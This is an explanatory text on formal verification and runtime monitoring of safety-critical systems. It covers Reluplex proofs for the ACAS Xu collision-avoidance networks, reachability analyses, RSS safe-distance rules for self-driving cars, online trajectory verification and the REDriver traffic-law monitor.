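Seven quantities describe an encounter: the distance to the intruder, the direction to it, its heading relative to the aircraft's own, the two speeds, the time until vertical separation is lost, and the previous advisory. The designers allowed nine values for the time and five for the previous advisory, and trained one network for each of the 45 combinations. Each network takes the other five quantities as inputs and produces a score for each of the five possible advisories. The advisory with the lowest score is the one chosen (the networks use the opposite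 sign from the formula above). Each network has six hidden layers of 50 neurons, 300 in all, and 13,305 parameters. All 45 networks therefore contain about 600,000 parameters, which take up 2.4 MB at four bytes each.

Unlike most learned components, these networks can be checked against a reference, because the table gives the intended advice at every grid point. It gives none between grid points, where a network could behave strangely without anyone noticing. Earlier certification work on the system included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues consider this insufficient because no finite number of tests can rule out faults among infinitely many possible inputs.

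### How Reluplex checks a network

Each neuron in these networks computes a weighted sum b of its inputs and outputs f = max(0, b). This function, called a rectified linear unit (ReLU), has two linear pieces. The neuron is active when b is positive, giving f = b, and inactive when b is negative, giving f = 0.

Reluplex, the program that Katz and colleagues wrote, looks for an input that violates a stated property. If it finds one, engineers have a counterexample that they can run through the network themselves. If it shows that no such input exists, the property holds for every input in the stated range, including all those between the table's grid points. The search works like this:

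1. Write every weighted sum as a linear equation. Write the permitted input range, and the violation being sought, as linear inequalities.
2. Give each neuron two variables, b and f, linked by the rule f = max(0, b).
3. Look for values that satisfy the equations and inequalities, using the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems. At this stage a neuron may break its rule.
4. Repair a neuron that breaks its rule by changing its b or its f, then repair any equation or inequality that this upsets.
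5. If the same neuron has needed five repairs, split the problem into one case where it is active and one where it is inactive, and search both.

If all the rules hold at some point, the values describe a violation. If every case ends in a contradiction, the property is proved.

Splitting on every neuron at the outset would work in principle, but 300 neurons give 2³⁰⁰ cases, roughly a 2 followed by 90 zeros. Reluplex avoids most of these cases. As it narrows the possible values of each variable, it can often establish that a neuron must be active or must be inactive, so it doesn't need to split on that neuron. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10% of the neurons was often enough to determine the rest in this way.

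They illustrate the method with a network small enough to solve by hand. It has one input x, two neurons and one output y. The first neuron receives b₁ = x, the second receives b₂ = −x, and the output is y = f₁ + f₂. Suppose someone claims that y stays below 0.5 whenever x is between 0 and 1. Reluplex looks for an x in that range with y at least 0.5:

- All variables start at 0. The output is too small, so Reluplex raises y to 0.5.
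- Since y = f₁ + f₂, it raises f₁ to 0.5 as well.
- The first neuron now breaks its rule, because f₁ is 0.5 while b₁ is still 0. Reluplex raises b₁ to 0.5.
- Since b₁ = x, the input becomes 0.5. Then b₂ is −0.5, and f₂ = 0 is correct.

Every rule holds, so x = 0.5 refutes the claim, and the search needed no splits.

It is true that y never exceeds 1 when x is between −1 and 1, and the proof splits on whether the first neuron is active. If it is active, x is between 0 and 1, the second neuron outputs 0, and y = x, which is at most 1. If it is inactive, x is between −1 and 0, the second neuron outputs −x, and y = −x, which is also at most 1. Together, the two cases prove the claim for all of the infinitely many inputs in the range.

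A quicker but cruder way to bound the output is to bound each neuron separately. Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so y is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the claim, because it ignores that the two neurons cannot both be positive. It is called an over-approximation because it covers every output the network can produce and some it can't. Splitting the input range at zero fixes the problem here, because one neuron is then always 0 in each half. Several later tools combine bounds with splits of this kind.

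No known method verifies every network quickly. Katz and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete, meaning it is as hard as a large class of logic puzzles that nobody knows how to solve quickly in general. They prove this by building such puzzles out of neurons. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are each 0 or 1, then 1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃) is 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. One neuron can therefore represent "or", and a large enough network can represent the whole puzzle.

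### Ten properties of single outputs

Katz and colleagues tested ten properties on the ACAS Xu networks. One requires that "clear of conflict" never gets the best score when an intruder is directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft. Reluplex proved this property for all 42 networks to which it applied, in just under 8 hours in total. Another requires the network to advise either "weak left" or "clear of conflict" when vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was "weak left". After 11 hours, Reluplex found an input for which the single network tested did neither. The network disagreed with the table for that input, as simulations had already suggested, and the researchers planned to retrain it.

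Of the other eight properties, five held on every network tested. A sixth, about the score of "clear of conflict" when the intruder is distant and slow, held on 41 networks after more than four and a half days of computing, and the search ran out of time on the other four. The search also ran out of time on a property that covers almost the entire input range and forbids strong turns when vertical separation is large.

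The last property failed on 35 of 36 networks. It stated that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scoring advisory when the intruder is distant and much slower. The researchers later decided that the behaviour was acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory, so the property itself was wrong. A proof tool can't detect this kind of mistake, and if the networks had satisfied the property, nobody would have had a reason to re-examine it.

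Rounding errors could also make the proofs wrong. Reluplex uses ordinary rounded computer arithmetic because exact arithmetic is at least ten times slower. Katz and colleagues monitored the rounding error but acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee correct results. *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) reports that a rounding bug made Reluplex return false counterexamples for two networks that satisfy the property about the worst-scoring advisory. Running the network on a false counterexample easily exposes the error, but a false proof would be much harder to notice.

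Verification soon became faster. Wang and colleagues' tool, Neurify, computes bounds on the network's outputs and splits only on the neurons that make those bounds loose. On their machine, Neurify took 1.5 seconds to check one property, that the network advises "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far away, compared with 61 hours for Reluplex. Neurify also took about nine minutes to settle the property on which Reluplex had timed out.

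### Why correct advisories do not rule out collisions

The standard measure of failure in this field is the near mid-air collision, which Julian and Kochenderfer define as two aircraft being less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet vertically. The separation minimum in controlled airspace is far larger, at 5 nautical miles (about 30,000 feet).

The head-on property covers intruders between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, with both aircraft flying at 960 feet a second or more. They will meet in less than one second, and in that time a strong turn moves the aircraft about 22 feet to the side. If the two are at the same altitude, every encounter that the property covers ends in a near mid-air collision by this definition. The network gives the right advisory each time, but many seconds too late to prevent the near collision.

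Julian and Kochenderfer, who also worked on Reluplex, call such properties sanity checks. Avoiding a collision, like staying inside the drone's geofence, is a closed-loop property. The system issues a new advisory every second, possibly from a different one of the 45 networks, and each may reverse the previous turn. A proof has to cover this whole sequence for every encounter that could occur.

### Forward from every starting point

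The usual way to follow all the sequences at once is reachability analysis, which computes the set of states that a system can get into. Julian and Kochenderfer applied it to their two notional systems, VerticalCAS, which advises climbs and descents, and HorizontalCAS, which advises turns. Their method has four steps:

1. Cut the space of encounters into small cells.
2. For each cell, use a network verification tool to find every advisory that the network could issue anywhere in the cell.
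3. Starting from the cells where an encounter can begin, compute all the cells that the aircraft could be in one second later under any of those advisories.
4. Repeat until a near mid-air collision appears among the reachable cells or the set stops changing.

If the set stops changing without including a collision, the system is safe for all later time, because another second adds nothing to the set. The method over-approximates the set by allowing every advisory found in a cell to occur at every point of the cell, so it cannot miss a collision, but it may find one that exists only in the over-approximation.

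For VerticalCAS, with an intruder in level flight, the analysis used 653,600 cells and took about five and a half hours of processor time to compute the possible advisories. It proved the system safe, even when the pilot's acceleration differed from the expected value by up to 5 feet per second squared. The proof failed when the pilot took three seconds to respond. The network kept reversing its advice because the pilot was still following an older instruction. Adding a rule against repeated reversals restored the proof.

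The analysis of HorizontalCAS used 74.1 million cells and 227 hours of processor time. It showed that the aircraft stay at least 1,046 feet apart if both fly exactly as modelled. When Julian and Kochenderfer allowed slight variation in the turn rates, the proof failed. They then retrained the networks with a lower penalty for alerts, which made the aircraft turn earlier and more often, and proved the system safe with turn rates varying by 0.2 degrees a second.

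That tolerance is much narrower than the one the designers assumed when they computed the table, which allowed the intruder to turn at up to 1 degree a second. Dynamic programming weights each manoeuvre by its probability, so the resulting table can leave a small risk of collision from an unlikely turn, whereas a proof has to exclude every possible collision, however unlikely. Julian and Kochenderfer therefore had to restrict what the aircraft could do in order to obtain a proof.

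Two further verification attempts failed. In the first, which allowed position errors of up to 5%, many cells permitted both a strong left and a strong right turn, so the network could in theory alternate between them until the aircraft collided. In the second, which gave both aircraft the same speed, the over-approximation let the intruder get closer than it really could.

### Backward from every collision

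Bak and Tran analysed the original ACAS Xu networks and found them unsafe, even assuming perfect sensors, immediate and exact turns, constant speeds, and an intruder that flies straight. A real system has to handle much harder conditions, but it should at least be safe under these.

Bak and Tran round the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings to a grid before the network receives them. This leaves finitely many possible inputs, so a computer can run the network on each one that matters instead of analysing its internals. To limit the number of inputs, the analysis starts from the near mid-air collisions and works backwards. It computes where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, keeps the states in which the network would have issued the advisory that leads to the collision, and repeats. If every backward path ends because no such states remain, the rounded system is safe.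 If a path reaches a state beyond the system's operating range of 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles), a collision can develop from an ordinary start. Bak and Tran then replay that start with the original networks and no rounding.

Researchers divided the possible collisions into 1,267,200 groups. The program usually needed less than a minute to find a case where the original networks also failed.

In one case, the network commands a turn as soon as a fast intruder comes into range, but the slow aircraft still ends up in a near mid-air collision. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might prevent this. Being slow does not always make such a collision inevitable. In a head-on encounter at 100 and 1,200 feet a second, the aircraft would meet about 47 seconds after the intruder comes into range if neither turned. In that time, a continuous strong turn would carry the slower one more than 3,000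 feet off the intruder's path.

In another, more disturbing case, the intruder approaches from behind while the aircraft is already moving away from its path. The network then commands a turn back into that path, causing a collision that would not have happened without the collision-avoidance system. In a third case, the network switches from a weak left to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision, just as the intruder passes directly behind the aircraft. At that point the angle describing the intruder's direction jumps from −180 to +180 degrees, although the intruder has barely moved. Bak and Tran consider this jump a strong candidate for the cause.

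Random testing would probably have missed some of the cases that the backward search found. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million simulations under the same assumptions. With both aircraft at the same altitude, each batch contained about 17 collisions, nearly all between a slow aircraft and a fast intruder. When the aircraft were converging vertically, batches averaged 0.07 collisions, or about one in 21 million encounters. The fastest aircraft to collide in these vertical encounters was flying at 343 feet per second, whereas the backward search found a case at 964 feet per second.

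Bak and Tran proved the system safe in 32 minutes when they restricted the aircraft's own speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet a second. The guarantee is narrow because that range, roughly 590 to 710 knots, is faster than airliners cruise, and the proof covers the version with rounded inputs. The proof also checks for collisions only once a second, so two aircraft closing at 2,400 feet a second could cross the whole 1,000-foot danger zone between checks.

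### Reconciling the two results

| | Julian and Kochenderfer, HorizontalCAS | Bak and Tran, ACAS Xu prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 notional networks, 125 neurons each | 45 original networks, 300 neurons each |
| Own speed | 200 feet a second | 100 to 1,200 feet a second |
| Intruder's speed | 185 feet a second | 0 to 1,200 feet a second |
| Intruder's path | Straight, or turning at up to 0.2 degrees a second after retraining | Straight |
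| Method | Forward from all starting states, with over-approximation | Backward from all collisions, with rounded inputs |
| If no proof is found | Inconclusive | Replay can confirm a real collision |
| Result | Safe | Unsafe |

Most of the disagreement comes from the speeds. Bak and Tran also ran their method on the original networks with the two fixed speeds that Julian and Kochenderfer had used. The method proved the rounded system safe for all 38,400 groups of collisions in about a minute. The earlier proof considered only an intruder that is slower than the aircraft and so can't catch up with it.

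The difference in method affects what can be concluded from a failure. If Julian and Kochenderfer had tried the full range of speeds, their analysis would presumably have reached a collision, but they could not have told whether the network or the over-approximation caused it. Over-approximation cannot be the cause of a replayed collision, which remains valid even if one objects to the rounding.

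In *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020) point out that Julian and Kochenderfer's safe result relies on checking the aircraft's positions only at separate instants. Between checks, two aircraft closing at 385 feet a second can get at most about 190 feet closer than they were at the nearest check. Since the proved separation is 1,046 feet, they still stay well outside the 500-foot limit.

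Clavière and colleagues closed this gap by covering all the moments in between. They analysed five of the original networks, with both aircraft at the same altitude, flying at fixed speeds of 700 and 600 feet a second, and the intruder first detected 8,000 feet away. In about 12 days of computing, they proved that 90.3% of the possible starting states were safe. The proportion fell to about 75% when the intruder approached from ahead on the left or right. The remaining 9.7% may still be safe, because this method also over-approximates.

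### Using the table where the network fails

An incomplete proof is still useful if something else can take over in the unproved cases. Clavière and colleagues suggest a monitor that switches to a more robust controller whenever an encounter starts in a state the proof does not cover. For ACAS Xu, the original table is an obvious candidate for that controller.

A hybrid controller would use the network only where engineers have proved that it agrees with the table. They could build it as follows:

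1. Cut the input range into boxes along the table's grid lines.
2. For each box, use a verification tool to check that the network can only give advisories that the table gives at one of the box's corners.
3. Mark each box where the check fails or runs out of time, and keep the table entries for it.
4. In flight, find the box that contains the current encounter. Use the table if the box is marked, and the network otherwise.

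The second step has to accept the advisory of any corner of the box. The network switches advisories somewhere between a grid point marked "weak left" and one marked "clear of conflict", but not necessarily on a grid line. A check that required a single advisory throughout the box would fail wherever two advisories meet.

The hybrid combines the two approaches to safety. Engineers verify the network where they can and leave it out where they can't. The switch resembles a runtime monitor, but it doesn't have to predict a collision in flight, because engineers have decided in advance where the network may be used. It does need accurate measurements, because it may look up the wrong box if the sensors misplace the intruder.

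Keeping part of the table on board takes memory, and saving memory was the reason for using networks. Julian and Kochenderfer's networks gave the same advisory as their tables 97.9% of the time for HorizontalCAS and 94.9% for VerticalCAS, but the share of boxes containing at least one disagreement could be considerably larger than the remaining 2.1% and 5.1%. If a tenth of the ACAS Xu table had to stay on board, it would take up about 200 MB, some 70 times as much as the networks.

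Agreement with the table is also a weaker criterion than safety. Following the table still leaves some collision risk, and Bak and Tran's counterexamples do not show whether the table would have avoided the same collisions. If it would not have, even a perfectly verified hybrid would collide. The closed-loop criterion that Clavière and colleagues use is better in this respect, but it takes far more computing and would require a second controller proved safe in the remaining states.

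### The limits of scale

ACAS Xu is a favourable case for verification because each network has five inputs, all with a plain physical meaning. Networks that process camera images are much larger.

Verification gets harder as the number of neurons grows, because each neuron may force a split into two cases. It also gets harder as the number of inputs grows. Rounding the inputs works for ACAS Xu because five quantities with ten values each give only 100,000 combinations. A colour image of 100 by 100 pixels has 30,000 inputs, and even if each could take only two values, the number of possible images would have more than 9,000 digits. Bak and Tran's method works on a network of any size but depends on having few inputs. Cutting the input range into smaller boxes also depends on having few inputs.

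Wang and colleagues tested Neurify on a steering network with this number of inputs and 10,276 neurons, modelled on Nvidia's DAVE-2 driving system. For ten random road images, they checked whether small shifts in the pixel values could change the steering angle by 30 degrees or more. When each pixel value could shift by at most 1, Neurify proved five images safe and reached its one-hour limit on the other five. With a limit of 2, it proved one image safe, found violations for two and timed out on seven. With a limit of 8, it found violations for all ten.

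This was a real advance in 2018, and the violations are useful in their own right. The proofs are weak evidence of safety because they cover only tiny neighbourhoods of a few images, and a car that steers 29 degrees off course would still pass. The property also does not require the original steering angle to be right. Such properties, known as local robustness, are common for images, where there is usually no precise criterion for correctness.

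In its 2025 report, the National Academies committee judged verification methods to be "orders of magnitude behind" the best perception models. It based this on the 2023 edition of VNN-COMP, an international competition between network verification tools. The leading method's results came from collections of small images, such as handwritten digits. Medium-sized networks remained difficult to verify because the computation required grows exponentially with the number of nested splits. For large image classifiers, memory was also an obstacle.

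Faster tools would not solve all of these problems. The committee notes that changes in the weather matter more in most applications than deliberate tampering with pixels, and that a simple limit on pixel changes often can't describe them. Fog, for example, alters thousands of pixels together, in a pattern that depends on distance. One line of research trains a second network to generate such changes and then verifies the first network against them. How well the resulting proof applies to real fog depends on how realistic the generated fog is.

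The committee is even more pessimistic about foundation models (very large networks, including large language models, that are trained on broad data for many uses). It concludes that existing verification methods cannot feasibly be scaled up to give meaningful safety guarantees for these models, and calls for new approaches.

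## Monitoring a safe-distance rule in self-driving cars

The learned software in a self-driving car is far too large for the proofs that worked on ACAS Xu, but a conventional program can still check the car's distance from others. The usual rule for drivers is to leave enough room to stop if the car in front brakes hard. That distance depends on both cars' speeds and brakes, so a fixed minimum like the 5 miles between aircraft would sometimes be too small and sometimes larger than necessary.

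Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) stated the rule mathematically in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They developed their model, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), at Mobileye, a company that develops driving systems. They wanted safety rules that engineers could check by reasoning, because they thought proving a car safe by driving it would take far too many miles.

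### Five rules and what they promise

RSS doesn't promise that a car will never crash. A car in the middle of a busy motorway, with others on every side, has no escape if one of them swerves into it, and the only sure way to avoid such positions is to stay in the car park. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues aim instead for a car that never causes a crash. They start from the "duty of care" in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others, and express it as five rules:

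1. Do not run into the car in front.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Do not insist on your right of way.
4. Be careful where you cannot see well.
5. If you can avoid a crash without causing another, you must.

The third rule covers a car that has a green light while another car is stuck in the junction. The car with the green light has priority, but it must still brake if it has enough distance to do so.

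The fourth rule is harder to make precise. If a car had to assume that any hidden spot might contain a vehicle coming at any speed, it could never pull out of a side road beside a tall building. RSS therefore lets the car assume a top speed for hidden vehicles and requires it to approach slowly enough to be safe from anything within that limit. Similarly, the car may assume that a child behind a parked car won't suddenly run out. Drivers routinely assume this, and traffic would hardly move if they didn't, but it means the rule doesn't cover crashes in which a child does run out, which are among those people most want to prevent.

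A car can obey all five rules and still kill someone. In one of the paper's examples, a pedestrian steps onto a crossing against a red light when an oncoming car is too close to stop. The car hits the pedestrian but isn't responsible under RSS. *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (2018) similarly guarantees that whoever follows the policy will not be held responsible for an accident, in a version of the model that includes delays. The delays complicate blame because two cars may register the start of the dangerous situation at different times.

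### The following distance

Suppose one car follows another along a single lane. In the worst case, the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The rear car takes a moment to react, may even be speeding up during that moment, and then brakes. The safe distance is the gap that just prevents a collision in this case:

d = max(0, v_r t + a t²/2 + (v_r + a t)²/(2 b_min) − v_f²/(2 b_max)).

The symbols have these meanings:

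- d is the smallest safe gap between the two cars.
- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear car and the front car.
- t is the rear car's response time.
- a is the most that the rear car may accelerate during the response time.
- b_min is the least braking that the rear car will apply afterwards.
- b_max is the hardest braking that the rear car expects from the front car.

The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, and the third is the distance it then needs to stop. The last term, the front car's stopping distance, is subtracted because the front car keeps moving forward as it brakes. If the result is negative, the formula sets the safe gap to zero.

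Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), with t = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b_min = 4 and b_max = 8 metres per second squared. The rear car covers 15.25 metres while reacting, reaches 31 metres per second, and needs another 120.1 metres to stop. The front car stops in 56.25 metres, so the safe gap is about 79 metres. If b_min is 6 instead of 4, the rear car needs only 80.1 metres to stop after reacting, and the safe gap falls to about 39 metres.

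Assuming stronger brakes roughly halves the gap, from 79 metres to 39. The two-second rule gives 60 metres at this speed. If each car is 5 metres long, a lane carries about 1,300 cars an hour with the longer gap and about 2,450 with the shorter one, so a manufacturer has a good reason to assume strong brakes.

If the assumption is wrong, the guarantee fails badly. Suppose the rear car keeps a gap of 39 metres, but a wet road limits its braking to 4 metres per second squared. If the front car brakes at 8 metres per second squared, the rear car hits it at about 18 metres per second, just as the front car comes to rest. The monitor would have raised no alarm beforehand, because the gap was safe according to the values it was using.

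### The proper response and the proof

Under RSS, a situation is dangerous when the gap is smaller than the safe distance. The rear car must then make the "proper response". It may accelerate by at most a during the response time t, and must then brake by at least b_min until the gap is safe again. If it is standing still in a dangerous situation, it must not set off. The distance check is a runtime monitor with braking as its fallback.

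Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car which always does this never hits the car in front:

1. The car sets off only when the gap is safe, and it cannot have run into anyone before it moved.
2. While the gap stays safe, there is no collision, because the gap has to become unsafe before it can shrink to nothing.
3. When the gap becomes unsafe, the car makes the proper response. The formula leaves just enough room for this even in the worst case, so the car either regains a safe gap or stops without a collision.
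4. If it has regained a safe gap, the argument continues from step 2. If it has stopped, it waits for a safe gap and the argument continues from step 1.

The argument covers a drive of any length, and it has the same form as the proof that the drone stays inside its fence. The difference is that the drone's safety depended on its own brakes and the wind, whereas the car's also depends on what another driver does. The proof needs these premises:

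- The front car never brakes harder than b_max and never rolls backwards.
- The rear car reacts within t, accelerates by no more than a while reacting, and really does brake by at least b_min.
- No other vehicle suddenly appears in the gap.
- The rear car knows the gap and both speeds correctly.

No value of b_max is both practical and certain to hold, because a driver cannot inspect the brakes of the car ahead. In the example with the 79-metre gap, a front car that brakes at 10 metres per second squared instead of 8 stops 11 metres sooner, and the rear car hits it at about 9.5 metres per second. An infinite b_max would remove the risk by treating every car ahead as if it were standing still, but the safe gap would then be 135 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject this option because traffic could not flow normally. They want regulators to set the values, because the values determine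 what drivers may assume about one another.

The full model also covers sideways movement. Two cars are in danger only if they are too close both along the road and across it. Two cars side by side might each accelerate towards the other at 1 metre per second squared for half a second, then brake sideways at the same rate. Each would move 25 centimetres, so they need 50 centimetres between them, plus a small margin for the way cars wander within a lane. A car must stop drifting if it gets too close to its neighbour, and brake if it comes up too fast from behind.

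The software works out the proper response to each nearby vehicle separately, then obeys the strictest limit. This works only because the RSS rules are designed so that the responses never conflict. If RSS also required a car to speed up when someone approached fast from behind, that could contradict the need to brake for the car ahead. A car can always brake for the one ahead, and RSS makes the car behind responsible for doing the same, whereas aircraft in dense traffic can run out of safe manoeuvres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that no collisions occur if every road user follows all the rules, including the ones about hidden areas, an outcome they call "utopia".

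Other researchers have checked the central part of the proof by machine. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion, to model the rules for driving along a lane and prove that no collision occurs. It then translates the model into Python code by steps that preserve safety, so the proof also applies to the code. This connects the code to the proof more strongly than in DAIDALUS, where engineers tested the code against the proved models. The proof does not establish that a real car and road match the model.

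### What the formula needs to know about the road

Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, asked how a car could determine the values the formula requires. Weast worked for Intel, which funded the study and ran a test fleet with Mobileye, so this serious criticism came from people who wanted RSS to succeed.

Friction between tyres and road limits how hard a car can brake. It varies with temperature, water, ice, road texture and the tyres themselves. Some materials grip so well that the friction force exceeds the weight pressing on the road, so a proof cannot put a firm upper limit on the front car's braking unless it also restricts which tyres people may fit.

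Slopes change how hard both cars can brake. On a road that drops 1 metre for every 10 metres forward, gravity reduces each car's braking by about 1 metre per second squared. In the running example, b_min falls to 3 and b_max to 7, and the safe gap grows from 79 to 111 metres. Bends also reduce the available braking, because the tyres use part of their grip to turn the car.

The rear car's own braking ability is also not fully known, since brakes fade when they overheat and weaken after a splash through a puddle. The front car may have upgraded brakes, or a driver who can press the pedal harder. Knowing the average grip of a stretch of road is not enough, because the front car may brake on tyre tracks that traffic has cleared of snow while the car behind, a little to one side, slides on ice. A boulder could also fall onto the road and stop the front car faster than any brakes could.

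To show how much these unknowns matter, Koopman and colleagues calculated safe gaps for two cars travelling at 25 metres per second, with a response time of half a second. The gaps range from 1.4 metres to 727 metres, with the largest for a rear car on ice behind a car with extremely good braking. When both cars brake well, with the rear car at 0.6 g or more and the front car at 1 g or less (g is the acceleration of gravity), the gap is about 40 metres. A car that always kept the worst-case gap would stay hundreds of metres back even on a dry summer road, which other drivers would not tolerate.

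Koopman and colleagues also found a case that the original formula misses, because it assumes that the front car can brake harder than the rear car has to. Suppose the front car can brake at only 4 metres per second squared and the rear car at 8, with both at 30 metres per second and the other values as before. The formula gives a safe distance of zero, because the rear car needs much less room to stop. But the front car begins braking half a second earlier, and the rear car gains almost 2 metres on it before its stronger brakes slow it to the front car's speed. If the rear car started closer than that, the two collide while braking, even though by the formula the rear car should stop well behind. Koopman and colleagues added a term for this case. The distance is small, but the error is a useful warning that a proof can have correct arithmetic and still leave out a case.

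### Smaller sets of conditions

Koopman and colleagues propose to preserve the proof by splitting the operational design domain, with its single worst case, into many small ones called micro-ODDs. One might cover driving at 54 to 56 miles an hour on a fairly flat, dry, divided highway, and another any icy hill. Each has firm limits on slope, friction and braking, so each gets its own RSS proof and safe gap. If the car is outside all of them, it falls back on defensive behaviour, usually stopping.

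Another part of the software decides which micro-ODD applies, and it can use hints as well as measurements. On a near-freezing day, it would assume a bridge is icy before detecting any ice. If a ball rolls into the street, it would slow the car sharply because a child may follow. City traffic would stop if cars always assumed a child was about to run out from behind every parked car, so the software needs a reason, such as the ball, to make that assumption. Manufacturers could begin with cautious settings, such as staying below 20 km/h in many conditions, and add faster ones as they validate them.

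This is a sensible way to organise the problem, but as Koopman and colleagues admit, it only moves the uncertainty to whether the car has chosen the right micro-ODD. If the car chooses a dry-road setting on an icy bridge, it keeps a gap of about 40 metres when, by their figures, it needs more than 600, and its safety proof does not apply. They suggest that the car might occasionally test its brakes, which would help on a uniform surface but would not reveal an ice patch 100 metres ahead.

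Industry has also responded with a standard, IEEE 2846, that sets out the kinds of assumption about other road users that a safety model must state. A regulator who sees "b_min = 6" can ask how the car achieves that in the rain. But stating the value does not give the car more grip, and the standard does not settle whether the value should be 4 or 6. In the running example, a value of 4 requires a gap of 79 metres, and a value of 6 requires 39.

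### Checking each plan before the car follows it

While RSS compares distances, online verification checks a car's planned path over the next few seconds. Researchers at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) took up this approach in a project with Ford. TUM's *Formal Methods for Active Trajectory Verification* explains that a proof before launch is infeasible because nobody knows the car's surroundings in advance, and that testing every situation is impossible. Despite its name, online verification is a form of runtime monitoring, because each proof covers a single plan moments before the car uses it, not the planner that produced it.

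Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020), in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, describe a safety layer that accepts a plan only if the car can still escape into a safe stopping manoeuvre. In outline, the check works like this:

1. The planner, which may be a neural network, proposes a path.
2. The verifier works out every place that other road users could reach over the next few seconds without breaking traffic rules.
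3. It looks for a manoeuvre that follows the new path briefly and then brings the car to a safe stop, without touching any of those places.
4. If it finds one, the car starts along the new path and keeps the stopping manoeuvre in reserve. If not, the car carries out the last manoeuvre that the verifier proved safe.

Suppose a car travelling at 10 metres per second is to follow a new path for one second. If it then brakes at 5 metres per second squared, it stops after a total of three seconds and 20 metres. The verifier has to show that other road users cannot enter this stretch of road in a way that leads to a collision. A stationary pedestrian who can accelerate at 2 metres per second squared could be up to 4 metres away after two seconds and 9 metres away after three. These regions grow so quickly that almost no street would be empty enough for the verifier to approve ten seconds of driving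 at once, so it helps to commit to only a short part of each plan.

Like RSS, the reserve manoeuvre supports a safety argument with no time limit, because the car always has a proved way to reach a standstill and gives it up only after finding another. As with RSS, the guarantee covers only crashes that the car causes. Pek and colleagues call this "legal safety", meaning that the car causes no accident whatever other road users do within the traffic rules. A driver who runs a red light violates that assumption.

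Pek notes that planners may produce a new path 20 times a second or more, which leaves at most 50 milliseconds to check each one, and that existing verifiers were too slow for this. Many also had no alternative when they rejected a plan, and could not guarantee safety for an unlimited time. A stored stopping manoeuvre deals with both of these problems. It also makes slow checks less of a problem, because a car whose verifier runs late can keep to the manoeuvre it already has.

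Unlike a simple distance rule, the verifier can account for measurement errors directly. In *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, Pek, Koschi and Althoff use formal methods to allow for uncertain measurements, uncertain behaviour by others, and disturbances to the car. If the sensors may misplace a cyclist by half a metre, the verifier enlarges the cyclist's region by half a metre. This works for errors of a known size, but not when the sensors miss the cyclist altogether.

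Althoff and Dolan (2014), in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, demonstrated an earlier version of the method in test drives of a real vehicle at Carnegie Mellon University. Pek and colleagues later demonstrated their version in critical urban situations. These demonstrations show that the method is workable, but they are far too few to establish a crash rate. The guarantee comes from the proof, and Althoff and Dolan limit it to the uncertainties and behaviours in their model.

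### Enforcing traffic law

Besides avoiding collisions, a car has to stop at red lights, signal before turning and use its fog lights. In *REDriver*, Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2024) built a monitor for such rules and tested it on Apollo, an open-source self-driving system. They wrote Chinese traffic laws in signal temporal logic, a notation for statements about how quantities change over time. Under one clause, roughly, if the light is red and the car is within 2 metres of the stop line and not turning right, its speed must fall below 0.5 metres per second within three seconds.

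REDriver gives each planned path a score for how far it is from breaking the law. If the speed limit is 90 km/h and the plan reaches 85, the score for that rule is 5, and a score of zero or less means a violation. When the score falls below a chosen threshold, REDriver changes the plan before the car acts on it. It finds the first moment when the score is too low, calculates which quantity would raise the score most if changed slightly, and adjusts that quantity.

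Sun and colleagues illustrate this with a car approaching a light that will turn red. The plan would put the car 0.75 metres past the stop line at eight seconds, when the light is red. The score first drops below the threshold of 10 at six seconds, when it is 6.15. REDriver calculates that each metre farther from the line adds half a point, so it moves the car's planned position at six seconds back by 7.7 metres to add the missing 3.85 points. It leaves the rest of the plan unchanged, and the control software brakes the car to follow the altered plan.

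This is a gentler intervention than an emergency stop, and some laws cannot be satisfied by stopping the car. Another part of the red-light clause requires a car turning right to move off within two seconds if nobody with priority is in the way. A guard that could only stop the car would break this rule every time it intervened. Schneider described the same difficulty in computer security, where halting a program cannot satisfy a rule with a time limit.

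The main evaluation took place in a simulator, at three junctions that the researchers chose because Apollo was known to break the law there. They ran each 100 times with and without REDriver:

| Junction | Legal runs, Apollo alone | Legal runs with REDriver, best threshold | Legal runs with REDriver, threshold 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double-lined | 40 | 99 | 80 |
| Single-direction | 18 | 96 | 35 |
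| T-junction | 45 | 55 | 43 |

Checks took less than 2.5 milliseconds on average and never more than 12, so speed is not an obstacle. The choice of threshold matters much more. With a threshold of 1.0, REDriver changed about 43% of the plans at the single-direction junction, compared with under 4% at the best threshold, and lost most of its benefit. Sun and colleagues attribute the loss to needless corrections, since many legal plans score 1. The best thresholds also come from the scenarios used to test REDriver, so it would probably do somewhat worse on unfamiliar roads.

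The large gains have less to do with safety than they appear to. At the first two junctions, Apollo broke the law because it was too cautious and stopped when it could have driven through a green light. REDriver corrected this, which cut the average trip at the double-lined junction from 71 seconds to about 45. That is an improvement in driving, but it isn't evidence of fewer crashes. At the T-junction, REDriver's corrections sometimes had no effect because heavy traffic often made Apollo issue an emergency stop command, which takes priority over the plan, as it should for safety.

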